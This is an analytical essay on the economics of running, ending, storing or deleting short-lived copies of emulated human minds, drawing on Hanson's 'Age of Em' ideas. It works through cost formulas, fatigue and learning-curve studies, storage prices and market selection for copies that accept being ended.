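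*Give me a break!* (Albulescu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 22 samples from studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt more energetic and less tired after a break, but their performance improved by an average of only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. If the standard deviation of output among workers is 20% of the average, that gain is about 3%. Restoring a saved state might do more, since it removes all the fatigue at once. The benefit grew with the length of the break, and Albulescu and colleagues think that recovery from very draining tasks may take more than ten minutes.

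Hanson's figure for fatigue suggests a similarly small gain. If performance falls by 0.1% per minute of work, a fresh copy is 6% less productive after an hour and loses an average of 3% over that hour. Replacing it with another fresh copy every hour can recover that 3%, plus the time a lasting worker spends on breaks, but it cannot make output several times larger.

The largest effects come from the third study, of hospital interns in the United States. For *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 doctors in their first year of training. They compared each intern's months with and without shifts of at least 24 hours. Interns reported a significant medical error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months with no such shifts, 9.8% of months with one to four and 16% of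 months with five or more. The odds of reporting such an error were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four long shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more.

Those ratios look severalfold, but they compare exhausted doctors with less exhausted ones, and the long shifts averaged 32 hours. They also measure mistakes, not the amount of work done. The interns judged for themselves whether fatigue had caused an error, and tired people may be quicker to blame tiredness. Errors they attributed to other causes rose much less, with odds 1.4 times as high in the months with the most long shifts. Barger and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which serious errors were 36% more frequent on the traditional schedule of long shifts than when shifts were shorter than 16 hours. The trial is probably a better guide to the effect of long shifts on errors, but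 no sensible employer of lasting workers would schedule shifts that long.

But fewer mistakes can be worth more than extra output. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and each mistake costs $10,000. If tired workers make three mistakes in 10,000 hours and fresh ones make one, using fresh workers saves $2 an hour, twice the cost of the hardware. Employers in such trades would also want to end copies before a long day is over. *Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* describes a review of medicine and other industries that found the risk of accidents was twice as high at around 12 hours of work as at eight.

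Together, the studies support a factor of two or three from cutting out rest and perhaps another 3% to 5% from freshness in routine work, but not a further gain of 50%. None of them tested Shulman's method directly, because nobody can search hundreds of saved states for one person's best hour. Output may vary more in work that depends on ideas than in typing, and an em saved during an inspired hour might be worth copying many times.

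### Costs that are easy to miss

A copy that works for an hour may do less than an hour of useful work. Suppose it spends the first ten minutes reading its instructions and the last ten writing down what it did, because it won't be there to answer questions later. That leaves 40 minutes for the task. A lasting worker then spends ten minutes reading the report and checking the work. At $1 an hour for hardware and a rest ratio of 1, the copy costs $1 and the lasting worker's ten minutes cost another 33 cents. The employer pays $1.33 for 40 minutes of useful work, or $2 an hour, which is the same as a lasting worker would cost if it needed no briefing, report or check.

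In the formula, k has to include all of these costs, but only the amount beyond what a lasting worker would incur, since lasting workers also need instructions and make mistakes. This extra cost is small for a self-contained job, such as repairing a tap at a given address. It is larger for drafting a contract clause that has to fit nineteen others, and it grows if the contract is split into smaller pieces.

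Hospitals face a similar problem when they shorten shifts, because a rested doctor who doesn't know the patients replaces a tired one who does. According to *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, a commentary on Barger and colleagues' study, some studies of shorter hours for trainee doctors found fewer complications or errors, some found no change and some found more. Poor handovers are one plausible reason for the mixed results. If so, losing what the tired doctor knew about the patients can outweigh the benefit of rest.

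Discarding copies also inconveniences customers. If only one of a thousand copies of a plumber is kept, a customer who calls about yesterday's repair has a one in a thousand chance of reaching a copy that remembers it. A new copy can read the file, but the customer may still have to explain everything again.

### Copying whole teams

Colleagues would have the same complaint every day, so Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams. In 2012 he raised the problem for friendships as well. If two friends make different numbers of copies, it is unclear which copy is whose friend, or which one to invite to a party.

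The teams Hanson imagined in that talk have a hundred or a thousand members, including most of each member's friends and lovers. The members of a team start with a shared past and end or retire together. Hanson thinks a team would usually avoid having two copies of the same person, because its members would find that strange.

Starting a whole team from the same saved moment saves briefing time as well as sparing feelings. If an operator instead replaces one member of a team of ten lasting workers with a fresh copy every day, and the other nine each spend ten minutes briefing it, that takes 90 minutes of their time, which costs $3 at $2 an hour. With a rest ratio of 1, the fresh copy has to work for more than three hours to make up for that cost. When all ten start from the same moment, none of them has missed anything. They can also plan a standard job together before the operator saves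 them. Two hours of planning by ten ems takes 20 hours of hardware time, but if the operator then starts a hundred copies of the team, each team's share is 12 minutes.

The saving lasts only as long as the team can work without sleep. If a project takes five days, its members have to sleep each night, and for that week they cost as much as any other lasting workers. Restarting the team from the same state each morning would remove the need for sleep, but it would also erase the members' memory of what they had done and told each other the day before. Even within a day, teams waste time because members wait for one another. If each member is idle for a quarter of the time, an hour of work costs $1.33 instead of $1. The operator could pause idle members, but they would miss what their colleagues said in the meantime.

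Copying whole teams therefore suits large numbers of similar jobs, each short enough for a team to finish in a day. Hanson expects it mainly in what he calls mass-labour markets, where team members would almost never separate and would mostly socialise with each other. In niche markets, he expects associates to coordinate less about when they are created or retired, so a fresh copy would more often join colleagues who remember things it doesn't.

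## When a copy's experience is worth keeping

An accountant who has kept the same client's books for five years knows where last year's mistakes were and which of the client's answers to check. A copy that ends every evening never learns any of this. Hanson's summary gives a figure for what such copies save, but not for the value of the lost experience. We can use the cost formula to calculate how much more productive a worker's memories must make it before ending it becomes a mistake.

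### The productivity test

Let g be retained experience, meaning how much more a lasting worker produces per hour than a fresh copy because of what it remembers. If a fresh copy produces one unit of output an hour, a lasting worker produces 1 + g. Then

cost per unit from a lasting worker = c(1 + r) ÷ (1 + g)

cost per unit from a short-lived copy = c + k/h

When starting a copy costs almost nothing, the lasting worker is cheaper only if g is greater than r. It must therefore produce more than 1.5 times as much as a fresh copy if it works sixteen hours a day (r = 0.5), more than twice as much if it works twelve (r = 1), and more than three times as much if it works eight (r = 2).

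Startup costs lower these thresholds. If starting and briefing a copy adds 25% to the cost of each hour it works, the threshold at r = 1 falls from 100% to 60%. Wide profit margins lower them much further. If customers pay $4 for an hour of a fresh copy's work and hardware costs $1 an hour, a lasting worker with r = 1 breaks even with a fresh copy at a 25% advantage, because its extra output covers the $1 cost of its rest.

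Suppose a firm uses digital clerks to check invoices. The template knows the rules and has years of practice, so a fresh clerk checks 100 invoices an hour. A clerk kept from day to day remembers which suppliers make mistakes and checks 105. With hardware at $1 an hour and a rest ratio of 1, the fresh clerk costs 1 cent per invoice and the kept clerk 1.9 cents, so the 5% gain in speed is far too small to justify keeping the clerk.

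Now take a lawyer who has advised one family business for ten years. Each new question takes an hour, which costs $2 including rest. A fresh copy with the same legal skill but no memory of the family must spend two hours with the file first, so its answer takes three hours and costs $3. The two would cost the same if the reading took one hour. (An analyst can treat the reading as a startup cost or as lower output, but counting it as both would make the fresh copy look worse than it is.)

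The client's time can cost more than the hardware. If the client values their time at $60 an hour, spending five minutes explaining things the old lawyer knew adds $5, which is more than the hardware bill for either lawyer. The file may also leave out things the old lawyer knew, such as which of the three siblings will object to a sale.

### Passing one copy's experience to the rest

Both examples assume that fresh copies always start from the same template. But an operator can let one copy sleep at the end of the day and start all of the next day's copies from its memories, as in Hanson's plumber example. Suppose 1,000 copies each work twelve hours a day, hardware costs $1 an hour, and a lasting worker rests one hour for every hour of work.

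| What the operator keeps each night | Hardware hours per day | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 copies | 24,000 | $2.00 |
| No copies, with the same template every day | 12,000 | $1.00 |
| One copy, which becomes the next day's template | 12,012 | $1.001 |

Renewing the template from one surviving copy costs $12 a day, which covers the twelve hours that copy rests. This pays for itself if the survivor's memories make the other copies 0.1% more productive. Keeping all 1,000 copies costs nearly $12,000 more a day, and the only added benefit is what the other copies learned that the survivor did not.

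This can reverse the result of the test. Suppose that after some years a lasting worker is 60% more productive because of lessons any copy in the trade would have learned, and a further 50% more productive because it knows its own clients. It is then 2.4 times as productive as a copy of the original template, so g is 140% and the lasting worker passes easily. It produces a unit for 83 cents, against $1 for the fresh copy. But copies of a renewed template already have the common lessons. They produce 1.6 units an hour at a cost of $1.001, or about 63 cents a unit, which makes them cheaper than the lasting worker.

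So only the experience that a worker's siblings lack should be compared with r. If the operator keeps one copy in every n, an hour of work costs c(1 + r/n), compared with c(1 + r) for lasting workers. Their separate experience must raise output enough to cover the difference. With r = 1, the required increase is 99.8% for 1,000 copies, 82% for ten and 33% for two. Lasting workers are therefore more likely to be worth keeping in small trades, where the cost of each survivor's rest is spread over fewer copies.

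Renewal still discards most of the copies' experience. Together, the 1,000 copies work 1,000 days between sunrise and sunset, and the next template remembers only one of them. If each plumber does one job an hour for 12 hours, the copies do 12,000 jobs a day. A boiler fault that occurs once in 12,000 jobs will then appear about once a day, but a survivor picked at random will encounter it only about once in 1,000 days. Copies can write up the fault for others to read before they end, but this takes time, and reading about a strange noise is much less useful than having heard it.

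Hanson expects employers to want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees, since they can copy the best trainee and ignore the rest. By the same reasoning, the operator does better to wait until evening and keep whichever plumber met the new fault than to pick one at random. If another plumber met a different new fault, the operator has to choose between them, unless it becomes possible to merge their memories.

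An operator can also renew a separate template for each client. If the family business calls for an hour every weekday, the firm could start each of the week's calls from the same saved lawyer and keep only the copy that takes the Friday call. Five calls would then cost $6 instead of $10, excluding storage. The lawyer would remember one call in five and have to read notes on the others, which is tolerable if the important conversations can wait until Friday.

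### General and specific skill

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker divided what workers learn into general and specific skills. General skills, such as double-entry bookkeeping, are equally useful to other employers. Specific skills, such as knowing how one firm codes its expenses, are useful only where the worker learned them. When a human worker loses a job, only the specific skills lose their value.

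Ending a copy need not destroy its general or firm-specific skills. The lineage can have a template with bookkeeping skills for every employer and another with a particular firm's expense codes. If the firm uses 500 copies, they all know its expense codes, and that knowledge survives when 499 of them end. Because human workers can't be copied, Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific skills doesn't separate skills specific to a firm from those specific to one job within it. Only knowledge specific to one job gives the firm a reason to keep a particular copy.

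In *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked managers how productive their workers were, focusing on the initial period in a job, to estimate how far general experience can replace time in the job. Earlier experience elsewhere was a far from perfect substitute, and its value varied greatly between jobs. A highly experienced template would therefore still start behind workers already in the job in many workplaces. The survey doesn't separate what every newcomer to a firm learns, which the firm could copy, from what only one of them learns.

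Caplin and colleagues also found that productivity grew faster than wages during this period, so estimating g from new employees' pay rises would give too low a figure.

### What learning curves imply

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper on "learning by doing" treated experience as a by-product of production. One of his examples was a rule from aircraft manufacturing that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type is proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of the total built cuts the labour per airframe by about a fifth. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, similar findings by Hirsch in other industries in 1956 led to the general idea of the learning curve.

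Suppose a digital worker improves with practice according to the aircraft rule, and the template has never done the job. A fresh copy takes an hour per item because every item is its first. A lasting worker takes half an hour over its eighth item, so at r = 1 that item costs the same from either worker. Counting the slower early items, the lasting worker's average time falls below half an hour at the 22nd item, so on this curve it becomes the better value after a day or so.

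A lasting worker's advantage disappears just as quickly once the operator saves a practised copy as the template. If the template has already done 1,000 items, a lasting worker that starts from it has to do 7,000 more before it works twice as fast as a fresh copy. At 20 items a day that takes 350 days, and the operator could have updated the template on any of those days.

Productivity grew much more slowly in Arrow's other well-known example, a steelworks in Horndal, Sweden. Output per hour of labour there rose by almost 2% a year for fifteen years without significant new investment. This is a total rise of about a third, and at the same rate output per hour would take 35 years to double. If a worker's memories improved its output at that pace, a lasting worker on twelve-hour days would need longer than a normal human career to make up for the time it spent resting.

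Neither figure measures one worker's memory. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) model a learning curve as a series of better decisions, each based on what the last repetition taught, and they note that the decision-maker may be the worker, the manager, the engineer or the head of purchasing. If an engineer redesigns a part to make it easier to fit, even a fitter with no memory of yesterday works faster. Output also rises for reasons unrelated to practice, such as better tools from another industry. A factory's learning curve therefore probably exaggerates what the factory would lose by replacing its fitters with fresh copies.

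Experience also loses value over time. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of commercial aircraft production, rejects the simple theory that a producer's unit cost must keep falling as it builds more. The data fit better if experience fades and only some of it carries over to the next generation of an aircraft. A saved template can't forget as a workforce can, so an operator could reopen a production line after ten years with workers who remembered it as if they had left the night before. If the product had changed, they would probably have to relearn part of the job, just as workers who had been kept on would.

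### Dividing a job among copies

The discussion so far has assumed that each copy does a whole job. Hanson expects many tasks to last about an hour, which means cutting longer jobs into pieces. Some of what a worker learns from one piece helps with the next. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, proposes this as a reason employers hire people for jobs made up of several tasks instead of buying each task separately. Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with large learning spillovers between them a workflow.

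In Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If a language model takes over the writing, and the programmer is half as productive at debugging code they didn't write, debugging fills the whole day and the model saves no time. Trammell cites a paper by Shen and Tamkin as finding much the same thing.

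An employer could lose money by using short-lived copies for part of a job. For example, suppose a program takes four hours to write and four to debug, hardware costs $1 an hour, and r = 1.

- A lasting worker who does both tasks costs $16.
- If a short-lived copy writes the code for $4 and the lasting worker then needs eight hours to debug it, at $2 an hour, the program costs $20.
- A single short-lived copy that does both tasks costs $8.

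Handing over half the job raises the cost by a quarter, while handing over all of it halves the cost. Similarly, in Trammell's model, automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some automatable tasks to stay good at the others. Automating the rest adds much more. An employer who tried short-lived copies on a few tasks and saw no saving could wrongly conclude that they would never save money.

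Digital workers can also get around the problem in a way that human workers can't. The copy that debugs can start from the final state of the copy that wrote the code, so it remembers writing every line. This works only if the tasks are done one after another. If four copies work at the same time, each spending an hour writing a quarter of the program, the one that then debugs the whole program will remember writing only its own quarter. It will need one hour to debug that quarter and two for each of the others, which brings the total for writing and debugging to 11 hours. If each copy debugs its own quarter, the total is back to eight hours and the program is ready in two, apart from any time needed to fix faults in how the quarters fit together. Employers would therefore do better to divide the work by part of the program than by type of task.

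A related model, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, describes a tradeoff in how human work is divided into jobs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a broad job wastes an expert's expensive time on easy work. But splitting the job forces each person who receives a piece to reconstruct what came before. The first problem would nearly vanish among copies if, as Hanson expects, all paid ems earn about the same, because an hour of a brilliant lawyer's filing would cost little more than an hour of anyone else's. A copy that took over part of a job would still have to reconstruct the earlier work, which suggests broader jobs than people have today. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of hour-long tasks unless each copy can inherit the previous one's memories.

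### The 15,000 accountants

The value of a template also depends on how long its knowledge stays current. In July 2000, Hanson argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, that companies would start running uploads while human labour was still expensive. Robert Bradbury (2000) replied in the same thread, *Corporate Uploads Take Over*: "What good do 15,000 copies of 1 accountant do me?" He wrote that an employer in a rapidly changing environment would want copies that learned new skills faster than humans. Copying people with scarce skills would also create bottlenecks elsewhere, since a company with 3,000 copies of a scriptwriter would need 3,000 directors.

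Hanson (2000) replied that a copy only has to be as good as a human to earn as much as one, and that learning faster might be better but wasn't necessary. He agreed that rapid change would make wages more variable and adaptability more valuable, but didn't see how this affected his argument.

Changes in what a job requires affect whether fresh copies would replace lasting ones, though not whether uploads would replace people. The effect depends on the kind of change. Suppose a new tax law takes ten hours to study. If 15,000 lasting accountants each study it, they use 150,000 hours. If one accountant studies it and becomes the template for 15,000 copies, the studying takes 2.4 seconds of hardware time per copy. Frequent changes of this kind make short-lived copies more attractive, because lasting workers each have to retrain.

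If instead 15,000 clients each reorganise their own accounts, no single template can cover all the changes. Each accountant has something different to learn, and one that worked for the same client last week has a head start. Bradbury's objection is therefore strongest for work where conditions change quickly and differently for each client. His point about directors concerns how many copies of one kind a market can absorb, and it would apply equally to lasting workers.

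### Experience and flexibility

A template that is updated every day also ages every day. Hanson expects ems to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more, depending on the job. This roughly matches evidence on people. *Why more companies are recognizing the benefits of keeping older employees*, from the Stanford Center on Longevity, reports that a combined measure of human functioning peaks between 55 and 60. Hanson thinks that after this peak, experience gradually makes an em's mind less flexible, until within a few subjective centuries it can no longer compete with younger ones. An em running at a thousand times human speed would live through 200 subjective years in 73 days.

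Hanson bases this on a general hypothesis that systems adapted to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, objected that old software often becomes more flexible with use. The operating system Linux began as a tool for one type of personal computer. After decades of revision, it runs much of the internet and forms the basis of Android phones. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson answered that such systems last because their core design, or architecture, still suits the problems people use them for. Programmers can keep adding features that the architecture supports, but each addition makes the architecture harder to change. When a new problem needs a different architecture, they usually have to start again.

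Whether this applies to minds depends on why people become less flexible as they age. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that people decline because their cells age, and that artificial neural networks can learn a new task using everything they learned before. If so, an emulation without cell ageing could go on learning. Hanson replied that not all mental decline is obviously due to ageing cells, and that neural networks have some architecture too. Evidence from humans can't easily settle this, because nobody has gained a century of experience without their body also ageing. The figure of 55 to 60 has the same limitation.

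If Hanson is right, a lineage will sometimes have to abandon its most experienced template and retrain a younger backup. This would be cheap for a large lineage. Five subjective years of retraining, running day and night, use about 44,000 hours of hardware. If 1,000 copies then work twelve hours a day for thirty years, the retraining adds about a thirtieth of a cent to the cost of each hour. For a single lasting worker with the same career, it would add 33 cents. That worker's replacement would also have to get to know the clients from scratch, because the backup was made before the worker met them.

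## Deleting, storing or slowing a finished copy

When a digital bookkeeper finishes its last invoice, halting it frees the processors it was using. Deleting its file as well frees only some disk space, which usually costs far less per hour than the processors. An employer can therefore have a strong reason to stop running a finished copy but hardly any reason to delete it. But if a copy works for only an hour, storing it can eventually cost more than running it did, because the storage fees continue after the work stops.

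### Computing and memory

An em's running cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed because, as Hanson explains in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, brains do so much in parallel. An operator can speed up an em by spreading it over more processors, or let several slow ems share one. Memory works differently. A slow mind remembers as much as a fast one, so its file takes up just as much space. For each hour of clock time,

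cost of running a copy = cs + m

where s is its speed as a fraction of human speed, c is the cost of computing at human speed (including energy and cooling) and m is the cost of memory. Suppose c is $1 and m is 1 cent. The copy costs $1.01 an hour at human speed, 2 cents at a hundredth of that speed and 1.1 cents at a thousandth. Computing and memory cost the same when s = m/c, here a hundredth. Below that speed, slowing the copy further can at most halve the bill.

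*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how Hanson used this reasoning to estimate the speed of the slowest ems. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, supplied figures for the brain's computing and memory. Estimates of the slowest worthwhile speed ranged from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

| Slowest worthwhile speed | Clock time for one subjective second | Running time at human speed that costs as much as five years of storage |
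|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 12 days | 2.6 minutes |
| One ten-billionth | 317 years | 0.016 seconds |
| One hundred-trillionth | 3.2 million years | 0.0000016 seconds |

The last column uses the same ratio. If an hour of storage costs a millionth as much as an hour of running, five years of storage costs less than three minutes of running.

At the middle speed, a copy that slowed down in 1709 would only now be finishing its first second. Grace remarks that at such rates "immortality looks a lot like dying". For an employer, retiring a copy this way is little different from storing it. Even at a thousandth of human speed, a copy needs almost 17 hours to do a minute's thinking, so an employer who might have questions for it later would do better to halt it and restart it at full speed when needed. Employers would pay for slow running mainly if copies or their lineages insisted on it, which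 depends on how they regard deletion.

The estimates vary so much because nobody knows how much computing a brain needs. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), which in 2015 would have cost $2 an hour at the low end and $700 billion an hour at the high end. For memory, AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* assumes 10 to 100 terabytes (TB) at $30 per TB, which comes to 0.7 to 7 cents an hour if the drives last five years. Hanson's range of speeds fits these prices if a brain needs at least 10^18 FLOPS. If it needs only 10^13.5, computing costs $2 an hour and the slowest worthwhile speed is between 1/290 and 1/29 of human speed.

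At every speed in Hanson's range, halting a copy saves more than 99.999% of its cost, so his estimate is precise enough for an employer deciding whether to halt one. It is too vague to show how a retired em would live, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias was sceptical of any estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million.

Another commenter objected that the ratio of processing to memory in real machines had been falling steadily. The reply was that the commenter's graph showed working memory instead of disks, and that the ratio looked fairly constant over sixty years. Grace's account also relies on the two prices continuing to fall at similar rates, which they haven't done since 2015.

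### Prices in 2026

Disk space costs about as much as it did in 2015. *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) compares eight years of receipts for a home server. A 20 TB drive that cost $249.99 in November 2024 was on sale two years later for $549.99, or $27.50 per TB. Data centres pay more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, a 30 TB hard drive cost $1,216 in August 2026, or about $41 per TB, up from $495 a year earlier, and two of the main manufacturers had already sold their output through 2027. AI Impacts had found that storage prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years over the long run, although they barely moved between 2011 and 2015. If the long-run trend had resumed in 2015, a terabyte would now cost about 12 cents.

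Computing has become much cheaper by some measures. Production figures in The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* imply that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 7 × 10^14 operations per second in a fast 32-bit format. Renting one cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, each operation costs about one-nineteenth of AI Impacts' 2015 price. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, each operation on the same chip costs no less than it did in 2015, and nobody knows what precision an emulation would need.

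With the 32-bit figure and Kretzschmar's disk price, memory costs about 17 times as much relative to computing as it did in 2015. This raises the middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed from one subjective second every 317 years to one about every 19 years. At that estimate, five years of storage costs the same as a quarter of a second of running. At the fast end of Hanson's range, it costs the same as 45 minutes of running, so storing a one-hour copy for five years would add about 75% to its cost.

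Even these figures may make storage look too cheap. They combine a wide range of computing needs with a narrow range of memory needs, and the memory range roughly assumes one byte for each synapse, or connection between neurons. At one byte per synapse, the synapse count in AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives 180 to 320 TB. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports an estimate of about 1,000 TB. A model detailed enough to need 10^25 FLOPS would presumably have to store far more than one byte per synapse.

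*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives much wider ranges for both, with computing at 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS and storage at 5 × 10^15 bits (625 TB) to about 10^28 bits. If low computing needs go with low storage needs, and high with high, the slowest worthwhile speed at 2026 prices is between a four-thousandth and a tenth of human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that memory and the connections between chips have replaced processing power as the main hardware limits on simulations of mammal brains.

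This would affect slow running more than storage. A halted copy can be kept on a disk, while a running one may need faster memory, and flash drives cost 18.6 times as much per TB as hard drives. A finished copy that nobody needs to talk to is therefore cheaper to store than to run slowly. In all these cases, halting the copy still saves about nine-tenths or more of the hardware cost.

### Storing 1,000 one-hour copies

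Suppose a copy works for an hour, computing costs $1 an hour and the copy's full state takes up 100 TB. If disks cost $27.50 per TB and last five years, storing the copy for that long costs $2,750, or 6.3 cents an hour, ignoring electricity and backups. After 16 hours, storing the copy has cost as much as its hour of work.

An operator who keeps the template can save space by storing only what changed in each copy. The template has 10^14 synapses at one byte each. To record a change, the operator has to store the synapse's new value, which takes one byte, and its position, which takes about six. If 0.1% of synapses change during the hour, the changes take up 0.7 TB per copy. (The 0.1% is purely for illustration.)

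A third method is to keep the template and a recording of everything the copy saw, heard and felt, without storing any part of the copy's mind. The operator can then rerun the hour if anyone needs the copy again. Hanson already expects ems to save audio-visual recordings of their lives. At 10 gigabytes per hour, the recordings for 1,000 one-hour copies take up 10 terabytes.

| What the operator stores | Total space | Cost per copy for five years | Cost per copy for 30 days |
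|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full copies | 100,000 TB | $2,750 | $45 |
| Template and changes, if 1% of synapses change | 7,100 TB | $195 | $3.21 |
| Template and changes, if 0.1% change | 800 TB | $22 | 36 cents |
| Template and recordings | 110 TB | $3.03 | 5 cents |

The cheapest method works only if the rerun exactly matches the original. Digital hardware can repeat a calculation exactly, but Hanson expects em hardware to be fault-tolerant, meaning it can keep running despite small errors. Unless the operator also logs those errors, the rerun may produce a copy that differs slightly from the original, including in its memories of the hour. Both space-saving methods also fail if someone deletes the template, so an operator who renews it daily has to keep the old versions.

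Hanson's claim that ems could afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes depends on the same ratio. At his middle estimate with 2015 prices, keeping each archive for five years adds about 0.005% to the cost of running the em. In this example, running the em for five minutes costs 8 cents, while storing a full archive for five years costs $2,750. The em could still afford to overwrite a single archive every five minutes, because it would pay to store only one file, at 6.3 cents an hour.

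### Reasons to keep a finished copy

A finished copy may be worth storing because a client might dispute the work. Hanson notes that archived copies can clarify what someone knew and intended for legal purposes. If a contract has an ambiguous clause, the lawyer's firm could restart the copy that wrote it and ask what it meant. Suppose one clause in 1,000 leads to a dispute within a year, and the copy's answer would save the firm $5,000. Storing each copy is then worth $5 on average. Storing only the copy's changes costs $4.40 for the year if 0.1% of synapses change, so the firm gains slightly. Storing a full copy would cost $550.

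Auditors could use stored copies in a similar way. If one copy makes a costly mistake, its owner could restart stored copies made from the same template to check whether they misunderstood the same instruction. A small random sample might be enough. Storing ten full copies out of 1,000 for 30 days costs about $450, compared with $45,000 for all of them.

A copy can also become the next template if the operator keeps it until comparing it with the others. Keeping all 1,000 copies in full while someone reviews their work costs $63 for one hour and about $750 for twelve, which is three-quarters of what the work itself cost.

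Most copies would lose this comparison. Reason quotes Hanson as saying that erasing all copies of a trained em might be a great loss, while deleting one made a few hours ago "could usually be seen as a rather small loss". A copy that has run for only an hour has had little time to learn anything the others don't know.

### Reasons to erase it

Hanson expects most ems to fear mind-theft, which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. A thief who steals a trained patent lawyer can sell its work for little more than the cost of hardware, because someone else has paid for the training. Erasing finished copies does little to prevent theft while the template is still on a disk.

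Erasing a copy and any recording of its work protects the secrets it learned on the job, because the template doesn't contain them. Suppose a lawyer's file has a one in 100,000 chance of being stolen each year, and the leak would cost the firm $1 million. The expected loss is $10 a year, twice what the copy is worth in a dispute, so the firm should delete the copy even if storage is free. It could reduce the risk by storing the copy's changes from the template separately from the template itself, since the changes alone would be little use to a thief.

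Liability can give an employer a reason to keep a finished copy or to delete it. A copy that can explain a sensible decision protects its employer, while one that noticed a dangerous fault and said nothing could lose the employer a lawsuit. The employer may not know which kind of copy it has until someone complains, and by then a legal duty to keep evidence might prevent deletion. A firm that expects its copies' accounts of their work to reflect well on it could promise clients, before any complaint, to keep the copies for a year. Its competitors might have to do the same or offer a discount.

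### When price alone predicts deletion

Price alone gives a firm the clearest reason to delete a copy after a short, cheap and frequent job that the client can check at once, such as replacing a tap washer or matching an invoice to an order. If one washer in 1,000 leads to a $100 dispute, a record that would settle it is worth an average of 10 cents per job. Ten cents would pay to store a recording for 30 days, but not the copy's changed synapses, so the firm would keep the recording and erase the copy. Little would be permanently lost if the firm could later rerun the copy from the template and the recording.

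The case for deleting a copy weakens as its job gets longer. A full archive takes up 100 TB whether the copy worked for an hour or a year, but a copy that has worked longer knows more and might have to explain more decisions. A year of full storage costs $550, which may well be worth paying for a copy that has done 2,000 hours of work at a computing cost of $2,000. In counselling or a confidential audit, a firm may still delete a long-serving copy to protect secrets, regardless of storage costs.

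These predictions assume that running a copy costs only about 16 times as much per hour as storing it. If Hanson's middle estimate is right, storing a copy for five years costs less than running it for one second, even at 2026 prices. Storage fees would then almost never justify deleting a copy, even the one that replaced the washer.

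## Which minds a market would select for copying

Suppose an employer asks a thousand digital bookkeepers whether they would let copies of themselves work for an hour and then end. If 999 refuse and one accepts, the employer can make a million copies of the one that accepted. Almost every bookkeeper at the firm would then accept, though nobody has persuaded the 999 or altered any mind. Employers who can find such workers get the hardware savings from short-lived copies, so the forecast depends on whether this kind of selective copying could fill a market with them.

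### The party nobody remembers

In his 1994 essay, Hanson applied this reasoning to wages before applying it to death. He argued that as wages fell, the dominant values would soon be those of the few initial uploads with the most extreme views, who valued life even when it was hard. After that, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to harsh conditions.

The same reasoning applies to the essay's gamble on copies that will probably face eviction. Suppose launching a copy in a new line of business costs $1,000. The copy has a 10% chance of earning $20,000 and a 90% chance of failing and losing its hardware, which ends it. But a lineage that launches a hundred such copies invests $100,000, gets back $200,000 on average, and loses money only about 2% of the time.

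Someone who regards eviction as death will refuse to make copies that might be evicted. A person who sees it as memory loss, like forgetting a party after drinking too much, will make them and will on average have twice as much money to spend on the next hundred copies. The second view therefore becomes more common, even if nobody changes their mind.

This process favors whichever attitude earns a lineage the highest long-term return. Hanson expected uploads who were too shy about copying to lose out. He expected the same of those who made copies just because they liked having them, though they would become more numerous for a while. A copy that cared so little about ending that it neglected its work would not help its lineage grow.

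In his later talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks the audience to imagine going to a party after taking a drug that will erase all memory of the evening. Late in the evening, they could think that they are new creatures about to die, or that they are the same people and will just forget tonight. He predicts that short-lived copies will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because a competitive world selects for it. Since this selection could happen even if the view is wrong, its popularity among workers would not be evidence that ending is a small loss.

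### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that some lineages accept ending while others insist on lasting, and that all of them spend their whole revenue on hardware for the next round of work. Then

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (cost of a lasting worker's output ÷ cost of a short-lived copy's output)^n

where the odds are the willing lineages' hardware spending divided by everyone else's. The price that customers pay cancels out, because both kinds of lineage receive the same price.

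If an hour of work costs $2 from a lasting worker and $1 from a short-lived copy, the odds for a lineage willing to work as short-lived copies double every round. If that lineage starts with a thousandth of the market, its odds go from 1 to 999 to a bare majority of 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds. If the lasting worker costs only 10% more than the copy, the lineage needs 73 rounds to reach a majority.

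| Willing lineage's starting share | Rounds to a majority if odds double | With a 10% advantage | With a 3% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 24 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 73 | 234 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 145 | 468 |

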